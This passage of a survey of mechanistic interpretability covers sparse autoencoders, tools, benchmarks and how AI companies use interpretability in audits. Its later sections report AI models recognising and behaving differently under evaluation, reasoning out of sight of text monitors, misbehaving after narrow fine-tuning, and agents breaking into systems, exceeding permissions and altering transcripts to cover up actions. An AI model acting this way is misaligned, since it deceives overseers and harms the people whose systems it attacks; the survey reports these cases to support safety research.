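Gao and colleagues found a different problem, which was that the scoring method rewarded recall much more than precision. The description "stop" got a high score for a feature that responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". If "stop" occurs 100 times in a text and follows "don't" or "can't" in ten of them, the description covers all ten cases in which the feature is active (100% recall) but is wrong about the other 90 (10% precision). The problem becomes more serious as dictionaries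 grow, because their features become more specific.

Templeton and colleagues added a simpler test for some of their features, asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a description of the feature fitted the text on which it was active. A description that is too narrow scores badly because some of that text won't fit it, but one that is too broad can still score well because the test leaves out all the text on which the feature is inactive.

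Both kinds of mistake were common enough to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. Lamsiyah and colleagues now regard a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence. They recommend testing the label on near misses (such as "stop" without "don't") and checking that it does not fit other features equally well. Their survey also describes experiments in which SAEs got similar average scores whether they were trained on randomised or properly trained language models, so a good average score in those settings could not show that the features reflected anything the model had learned.

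Automatic labelling still helped the method spread. Researchers could report an average score with error bars instead of just saying that the features looked meaningful, and reviewers could compare that score with a baseline. Anthropic also published web pages where anyone could browse the features and the text that activated them. Readers who could not follow a proof about trigonometric identities could see that a feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

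### A curve to improve

An SAE has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Letting more features be active improves the reconstruction but makes it harder to interpret. Researchers plot the reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features, and a new design counts as an improvement if its curve is lower than the old design's. Reviewers at machine learning conferences are used to judging papers that make this kind of comparison.

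Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 SAEs that have finished training. The percentages below, calculated from that formula, show how much of the variation in the activations an SAE fails to reproduce.

| Features active at once | Dictionary of 1 million | Dictionary of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36% | 30% |
| 128 | 28% | 23% |

Allowing four times as many active features reduces the error slightly more than making the dictionary 16 times larger. The formula also includes a minimum error that remains however large the dictionary is. With 32 active features, this minimum is about 20%. Gao and colleagues suspected that part of each activation is noise or has some other structure. Explaining the remaining error became a research question too.

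Most of the new designs changed how the SAE decides which features are active:

| Design | Rule | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One calculation decides whether a feature is present, another how strongly | Avoid shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | A feature counts only above its own learned threshold | Avoid shrinkage |
| TopK | Keep the *k* largest values for each input | Set L0 directly, with no penalty to tune |
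| BatchTopK | Keep an average of *k* values per input across a batch | Use more features on complicated inputs |

For example, suppose an encoder gives one input the values 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 and another the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and *k* is 2. TopK keeps the two largest values for each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, three from the first input and one from the second. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

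Each design beat an earlier one on some measure. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the original SAE and was comparable to the gated version. BatchTopK then improved on TopK's reconstruction, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its results against JumpReLU as mixed on how well the language model still predicted text. Barez and colleagues say JumpReLU has the strongest reconstruction but needs the most tuning.

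The value of these improvements is less clear. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers propose new designs faster than anyone replicates the old ones, and that gains on the curve do not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks. Comparisons with the original design also partly reflect its shrinkage, a known fault. Two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their features, so a small advantage for a new design could be luck. Few papers have checked for this properly.

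Faults in the features led to more papers. In feature splitting, a feature from a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. This is helpful if a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks, but not if it splits into several that activate on the word regardless of its meaning. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some words because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if the dictionary also has a feature for "short". Anyone who relied on the general feature to find words that start with S would miss some without knowing it. Researchers have responded with dictionaries that nest small sets of features inside larger ones, or that link general features to specific ones.

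A third group of papers changed what the network is trained to predict. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a small number of active features, so its features describe what the layer does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

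Researchers can then replace all the MLP layers in a model with the transcoder's predictions. In an 18-layer model, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test passages. Researchers can get an exact match on a single passage, but only by copying the original model's attention patterns and adding back the remaining errors. Barez and colleagues advise rechecking the match for each new model and task.

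Researchers needed few resources to begin all this work. For their experiments on indirect objects, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 7 million sets of activations from 10,000 documents. OpenAI's largest run used nearly 6,000 times as much data. A small group could test a new rule on GPT-2 small or a Pythia model and publish a curve of the results. Researchers who didn't want to design new SAEs could use existing ones to study new subjects. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists papers on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on SAEs whose features are only on or off, and on how to judge features without written explanations. Anthropic has also reviewed work that applies SAEs to models of proteins and cells.

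### What the citations count

More papers led to more citations. Every new design needs a baseline, and researchers often choose the original design. Gao and colleagues took theirs from *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Barez and colleagues note that the original design now serves mainly as a baseline to improve on. The early works therefore gain a citation from each paper that claims to have improved on them. Researchers also cite them in a routine opening sentence about the promise of SAEs, and those citations are weak evidence of whether the researchers relied on the results.

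Citation totals are unusually hard to measure, even for peer-reviewed work. The Pythia paper's author order changed when ICLR published it, so the proceedings list it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Papers from 2026 still cite it differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists the conference version under Huben. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) list the 2023 preprint under Cunningham. Lamsiyah and colleagues also put Cunningham first but give the year as 2024. An index that does not merge these variants will split the paper's citations among several entries.

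Citations to company reports are also hard to count in Scopus and Web of Science. These databases mainly cover journals and conference proceedings, so a page on Anthropic's website normally has no entry of its own. Google Scholar gathers documents from across the web and creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so it can count citations to a report that no journal published. *Scaling Monosemanticity* now also has two versions, because Anthropic posted a conventional preprint in May 2026, two years after the web report.

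The choice of index also affects how large the subfield appears. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched formal publication databases in 2025, the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 23 publications for 2024, fewer than Khanbayov and Kurban found at just five conferences. A citation total for any of these works means little without the name of the index and the date, and comparing a web report's total in one index with a conference paper's total in another is unreliable.

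### Are SAEs still growing in 2026?

Researchers still publish many papers on SAEs, but the leading laboratories no longer treat them as the main route to understanding a model. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described sparse dictionary learning as the most popular way to break a network into parts without deciding in advance what to look for. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers work up to 12 October 2026, gives some idea of later developments.

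| Main topic of the study | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary design | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All topics, including others | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve, because they selected the studies for a review and counted a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year. Still, they counted more studies for 2026 than for 2025, with more than two months of 2026 left. New dictionary designs fell from 23% of the studies to 15%, while work on speech and images rose sharply, so more researchers seem to be applying SAEs than redesigning them.

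The total is 25% higher than in 2025, which is less than the 45% growth in accepted papers at ICLR. The survey isn't designed to measure SAEs' share of machine learning research, and the year is incomplete, but if the survey were a fair sample, that share might be shrinking even as the number of papers rises. Papers on SAEs can still pass review. ICLR 2026 accepted *Priors in Time*, which shows that standard SAEs treat the concepts in a text as independent from one moment to the next, although a language model's activations depend heavily on what came before.

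The change of direction is clearer at the companies. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. By then, SAEs had done no better than simpler methods in some tests, which weakened the case for relying on them.

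No single method has replaced sparse autoencoders. One candidate, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), keeps the structure of an autoencoder but replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One model describes the activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activations. The explanation is already in English, so it needs no separate labelling step, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a model can pass standard tests of such methods without using the activations, so a good score may only reflect good guesses.

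Another candidate, the Jacobian lens, needs no dictionary. It reads concepts from a layer by calculating how small changes in the layer's activations would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in a text. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced an improved version that groups similar activations and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. Other researchers have gone back to older statistical methods. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses independent component analysis, which had matched SAEs in one layer of Pythia in 2023. In one example, it follows the word "bank" through a model's layers in a paragraph that uses the word for both a financial institution and the edge of a river.

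The original reason for SAEs is now in dispute too. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that superposition was not why neurons in early models seemed to have several meanings. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than those of 2023, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when researchers consider their positive and negative activations separately. Some researchers at OpenAI called this result historic, while several interpretability specialists were much less enthusiastic. If the finding is confirmed, researchers could interpret many neurons directly and would have less need for an SAE's dictionary.

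SAEs remain in use alongside the newer methods. In June 2026, Anthropic published work on SAEs that average a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation, and called SAEs a valuable tool. Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore models' internals, announced more SAEs in May and June, in posts that also announced natural language autoencoders and a tool for examining attention heads.

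## How much did free tools, released models and benchmarks help?

Free tools spared mechanistic interpretability researchers much of the programming and most of the computing, which very probably helped the field grow, though nobody seems to have measured how much. There are good figures for what the tools contain and the resources used to make them, but few for how many papers rely on them. The two main benchmarks came out in 2025, too late to explain most of the growth, and one of them includes measures on which an SAE can score worse the longer it trains. Convenient tools may also have kept much of the research on a few small models.

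### Getting inside a model

Most experiments in the subfield require a researcher to read or change a network's activations while it runs. PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, computes activations but doesn't normally keep them, so a researcher writes a hook, a short function that runs whenever the network reaches a chosen layer. TransformerLens, a 2022 library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, provides versions of popular models with the access points already built in. A researcher can ask for the output of a particular attention head by name, which makes activation patching much quicker to program.

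NNsight works with a model's original code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same experiment with and without it. The experiment raises the values of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, so that it completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines of code with a standard hook and three with NNsight.

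A single extra setting saves more by sending the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on them. Without such a service, a researcher needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory, spread over several machines, just to load a model with 530 billion weights.

### Finding features without training an SAE

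SAELens is a library for training SAEs and loading ones that other people have trained. Decode, the organisation behind it, also runs Neuronpedia. Training one SAE on a small model takes little compute, but following a computation through a modern model may require an SAE for every layer.

In *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models, sparing other researchers the work of training their own. The SAEs covered every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of the one with 27 billion. The work used over a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3 had. It also took about 22 petabytes (22 million gigabytes) of disk space, because training an SAE on one part of one layer of the 9-billion-weight model could mean storing about 110 terabytes of activations. Earlier SAEs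 for modern models mostly covered a single layer, and the ones from Anthropic and OpenAI were for models whose weights are secret.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the successor, which covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Making it took 110 petabytes of storage, about five times as much as before. It includes transcoders as well as SAEs, and versions for the chat-tuned models. However, it has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

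Neuronpedia lets people explore these collections in a web browser. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It included a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and focused on researchers. At the time, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia Platform for Accelerating Research*, SAEs and their data were scattered and in incompatible formats. Users can now search for a feature, test it on their own text and steer a model with it, without any setup or a graphics card.

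### One project, from question to figure

Google DeepMind's announcement shows a Gemma 3 feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A student who wants to know whether this feature affects the model's judgement of an email could plot the probability that the model calls the email a scam against the feature's value.

| Step | With the tools | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find the feature | Search Neuronpedia for "scam" | Store activations for billions of tokens, train an SAE and label its features |
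| Check what it responds to | Paste in fraudulent and honest emails | Write a program that runs the model and the SAE and displays the results |
| Measure it on 1,000 emails | Load the released SAE and record the activations with a library | Write hooks for this model |
| Change it and record the answers | Add a few lines to the same program | Write and debug more hooks |
| Draw the figure | Plot the results | Plot the results |

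The tools could reduce months of work to a few days, mostly by removing the first step. They help much less with checking whether the answer is right. The student still has to choose honest emails that resemble scams, compare the feature with randomly chosen ones, and test whether a simple probe would do as well. A figure can look convincing even if the researcher skipped all three checks.

### How much do people use them?

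Papers that build on a release are the clearest evidence of its use. Google DeepMind says researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study why models hallucinate, how to find secret information stored in a model, and how to train safer models. The makers of both benchmarks discussed below also tested Gemma Scope SAEs. These examples show that other groups have found the collection useful, but they don't show how many have used it.

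Lin reports that Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features from 11 models in March 2025, along with over 50 million explanations. Those figures measure what the site offers, and the announcement doesn't include the number of users. Download counts can overstate use, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly. Citation counts can understate it, since researchers may use a tool without citing it.

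A better measure would be the share of workshop and main-track papers whose code uses each tool, but nobody seems to have counted this for TransformerLens, NNsight, SAELens, Neuronpedia or Gemma Scope. It is therefore plausible but unproven that these tools drove the subfield's growth. The timing gives some support, since Gemma Scope appeared in August 2024, before the number of main-track papers rose from 27 to 100 in a year. But most of the tools came too late to explain the first accepted papers in 2022 and 2023.

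There is some evidence that convenience influences people's choice of method. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of explainability methods why they had picked the one they used in a recent project, and let them give more than one answer.

| Reason | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |

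The sample was small and self-selected. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 52.9% would be compatible with a true share from about 37% to 69%. Most respondents (70.6%) had used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced the output, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. The survey is therefore weak evidence of why people choose SAEs or circuits.

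The researchers also surveyed nine people who used only models simple enough to understand directly. Six cited rigorous backing and five cited ease, so people can value both rigour and convenience, though nine people are too few to establish much. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. People who cannot check quality have little except convenience and reputation to guide their choice, and benchmarks are meant to give them a better guide.

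### SAEBench: eight tests for SAEs

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs that did well on that measure also did well on others. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and evaluated them on eight tests.

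| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the language model still predict text well from the reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Does a written description of a feature predict where it is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can a probe detect a known concept from only a few features? |
| Absorption | Do specific features stop a general one from activating? |
| RAVEL | Can researchers change one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave its language alone? |
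| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does deleting a few features stop a probe for profession from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the features for one category harm only the probe for that category? |
| Unlearning | Can researchers suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming the rest? |

Reconstruction, the older measure, did not reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but led on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs they made absorption worse and lowered SCR scores.

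These results depend partly on the model. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work.

A year later, one of SAEBench's authors audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin first ran the tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random choices within each test. The variation in scores shows how large the gap between two SAEs, each tested once, must be before it means anything.

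| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of sparse probing, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. More seriously, when the tests deleted 500 features, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With ten features deleted, SCR scores still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

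Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to check how many of them each SAE had found. When the SCR test deleted many features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

The remaining tests are more useful for detecting large differences between SAEs than small ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each from different random starting points. On several tests, including one version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Many papers on SAEs similarly compare a design with a slightly altered version of it. When the SAEs differed more, the tests ranked them in broadly the same order.

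The audit weakens SAEBench's best-known result but does not overturn it. SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs led. RAVEL and sparse probing are noisier than researchers had assumed but still usable. Chanin did not examine absorption, and reducing it was one reason Google DeepMind used a version of the Matryoshka method in Gemma Scope 2.

The newer version of sparse probing did best in the audit. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original, so more and better data may fix some of the other tests.

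### MIB: two meanings of faithfulness

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared many kinds of methods, not just SAEs. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers the indirect object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It uses four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers kept part of the data private so that nobody could tune a method to the final test.

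One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers wanted the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted every component that affects the result, including harmful ones. The benchmark starts from this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

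Each term is a logit difference, here the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that fits a comparison input. "Empty" is the difference when researchers replace every component's activations with those from the comparison input. Suppose the difference is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a difference of 2 recovers 6 of the 8 points between them, for a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with a difference of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25.

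The circuit that scores 1.25 does the task better than the model but does not describe the model accurately. Leaving out the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which work against the right answer, could cause this. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores. A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from 1, so lower is better. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, so a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size.

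The table gives some of the CMD scores, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama | Colours, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

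Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement without making it. A version that uses integrated gradients repeats the estimate at several points between the two inputs, and one form of this version had the best average on both CMD and CPR. Methods that choose individual connections clearly beat those that choose whole components, and all of them beat chance. These results are good evidence of progress in finding circuits, though scores were worse on the science questions, which are closer to the tasks people give chatbots.

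Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a concept inside a model. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may represent that it has to carry a one. To test a proposed location, researchers replace the activations there with those from a run on 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If they have found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The scores below are the percentage of such transplants that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

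| Method | Position of the right answer in easier science questions, Gemma | Continent of a city, Gemma | Carrying the one, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at once | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search did best, as expected, because it learns new directions from examples of the concept. SAE features were generally no better than ordinary neurons, which is a fairer comparison because the researchers selected both with the same procedure. But the benchmark covers only concepts that researchers already have in mind, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

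MIB also provides a rare measure of uptake. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB and drew four teams, with ten methods between them. One of MIB's 23 authors led one of the teams. The entrants improved on the published results. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the best CPR for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. Another improved its circuits by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of the data to the next. Still, four teams is a small turnout for a subfield with about 100 main-track papers that year.

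The papers introducing SAEBench and MIB appeared in March and April 2025, and ICML published both that summer. Of the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's count, probably only NeurIPS had a 2025 deadline late enough for authors to use either benchmark as described in those papers. The benchmarks may have helped later papers get accepted, but they can't explain the subfield's earlier growth.

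### The same few models

Shared tools encourage people to study whatever the tools support. Layer 12 is the only layer of Gemma 2 2B for which Gemma Scope has SAEs of every size. Karvonen and colleagues trained the main SAEs for their benchmark on that layer, and Chanin used it for most of the tests on real models in an audit of the benchmark. A quirk of layer 12 could therefore affect both the benchmark and the audit.

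Using the same models makes results easier to compare. Small models were popular before most of these tools existed, and they have remained so. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. More capable open models were available by then, but the researchers suggest that papers kept using weaker ones partly because the stronger ones were difficult to run.

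Weak models limit the questions researchers can ask, because nobody can find the circuit for a skill the model doesn't have. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small scored 92% on the indirect object task but 6% on the colour questions and 0% on addition. Mueller and colleagues included two little-studied tasks partly because they worried that researchers were improving methods only on familiar ones.

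NDIF and Gemma Scope 2 make larger models easier to study, but they may also lead researchers to concentrate on a different set of models and tools. Google DeepMind's announcement recommends one range of SAEs for most people, even though the team had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, planned to replace Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2 in its teaching material, so many newcomers will probably start on the same new models.

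## What have AI companies adopted?

Academic papers on mechanistic interpretability mostly deal with small models that anyone can download. AI companies can also examine the much larger models they sell, and by 2026 three of the leading ones had put some of the research to practical use. Anthropic examines the internals of its Claude models before releasing them. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to catch people trying to misuse it, and OpenAI uses probes to help monitor its AI agents. Probes have come closest to everyday use. They are among the oldest and simplest methods, and they detect something in a model without explaining how the model works.

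A company can adopt interpretability at four levels, each of which is better evidence than the one before that the methods are useful:

- It keeps a research team, which shows that its managers expect the work to pay off eventually.
- It publishes demonstrations on its own models. These can show that a method has a real effect, but the company chooses the examples.
- It uses a method to check a model before release, when the result could still change what the company concludes about the model.
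- It runs a method in a working product, where the method must be cheap and make few mistakes over a very large number of requests.

### Research teams and demonstrations

Anthropic has had an interpretability team since its first year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that without seeing inside its models, a company cannot predict or rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception, and struggles to find firm evidence that the danger exists. When the team advertised for more researchers in April 2024, it still described mechanistic interpretability as a small but quickly growing field.

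A month later, in its best-known demonstration, the company briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which its researchers had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The model kept bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations, so anyone could see that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. But the altered model had no practical use, and the company had picked one striking feature from millions.

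OpenAI's main demonstration dealt with a real safety problem called emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that after further training on insecure code, GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

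To find out why, the OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for the ones that mattered in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the retrained ones on 44 questions that tend to bring out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the original model with each, to see which made it misbehave.
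3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, after limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then checked that turning these features down made the retrained models behave better.
4. They read the texts on which the ten features were most active.

The most powerful of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by telling it to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Playing a villain is an easy way to produce bad car advice, so further training on such advice would strengthen that character. This would explain why the model also gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such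 as robbing banks.

The feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the retrained model still scored 0% on the behavioural test for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A company that monitored the feature might catch contaminated training data that ordinary tests would miss.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions were favourable. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after only a short period of extra training. When they ranked features without using those questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but they did not know whether they could have identified the causes without the questions. They also reported faster progress with SAEs than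 with simpler methods, which is useful evidence for SAEs, though it is an impression rather than a measured comparison.

An academic group has since found much the same thing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on four models with public weights. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The group also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as OpenAI's explanation would predict. The explanation is therefore better supported than most company demonstrations, but OpenAI's paper proposed an early-warning system without describing one in use.

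### Checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran before release. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, is the clearest case so far of interpretability affecting a company's conclusions about a model it was about to sell.

Anthropic tests its models in staged situations that give them a chance to do something harmful. The investigation began because Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, as Smith and colleagues recount. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have learned to recognise tests. It sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test, but it could also have recognised tests without saying so.

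Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training to see what had changed. They also trained probes to detect the model's awareness of being evaluated. Most importantly, they suppressed the representations connected with this awareness and repeated the tests, using both scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and longer conversations with an auditor.

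Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that some of the features in question became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, which suggests that it had detected something artificial about them. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

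The perfect score had therefore overstated how well the model behaved, but the model still compared well with its predecessors, so the finding qualified Anthropic's conclusion without overturning it. It would have been hard to settle the matter with behavioural tests alone, because the model might have recognised a more realistic test too, without saying so. Still, suppressing a feature can affect more than the model's ability to recognise tests. A feature that responds to artificial-looking emails might also help the model recognise a real fraud, and the model could behave worse without that help. The increase in misbehaviour is therefore not an exact measure of how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it believed that a situation was real.

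Readers of the card disagreed about how much the awareness mattered. In the forum discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one person argued that awareness was not the main explanation for the good scores, since the model could not have told some of the tests from ordinary use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, because a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely. A reader also counted 26 pages on the model's internals, more than in any of the card's other main sections, which is a sign of how much effort Anthropic put in but not of how much it learned.

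### What Anthropic does in 2026

Anthropic has continued these checks with newer methods. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. Training does not directly reward the autoencoders for true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents assigned to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

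SAEs have also stayed in use. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's researchers estimated which of the SAE's features had most affected the model's output. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels can lead readers to assume more than the evidence supports, because automatic labels have often turned out to be too broad or too narrow.

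Outsiders cannot repeat these audits or verify what Anthropic found in Claude, because Claude's weights are secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did release their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models, so other researchers can test the method.

Anthropic's team has changed its priorities and now aims for research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave in December 2026 was that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read only text will miss more, and companies will have a stronger reason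 to inspect activations.

Lindsey's other main reason was that Anthropic needs to explain incidents after they happen. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team has helped investigate such cases, including one from testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted, which the model may leave out or misstate in its written account.

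Other investigators have worked without such evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR wrote a 91-page report on the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR had no access to the main model involved, so it had to rely mostly on transcripts, some of which the agents had altered.

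### Probes on Gemini, and what they cost

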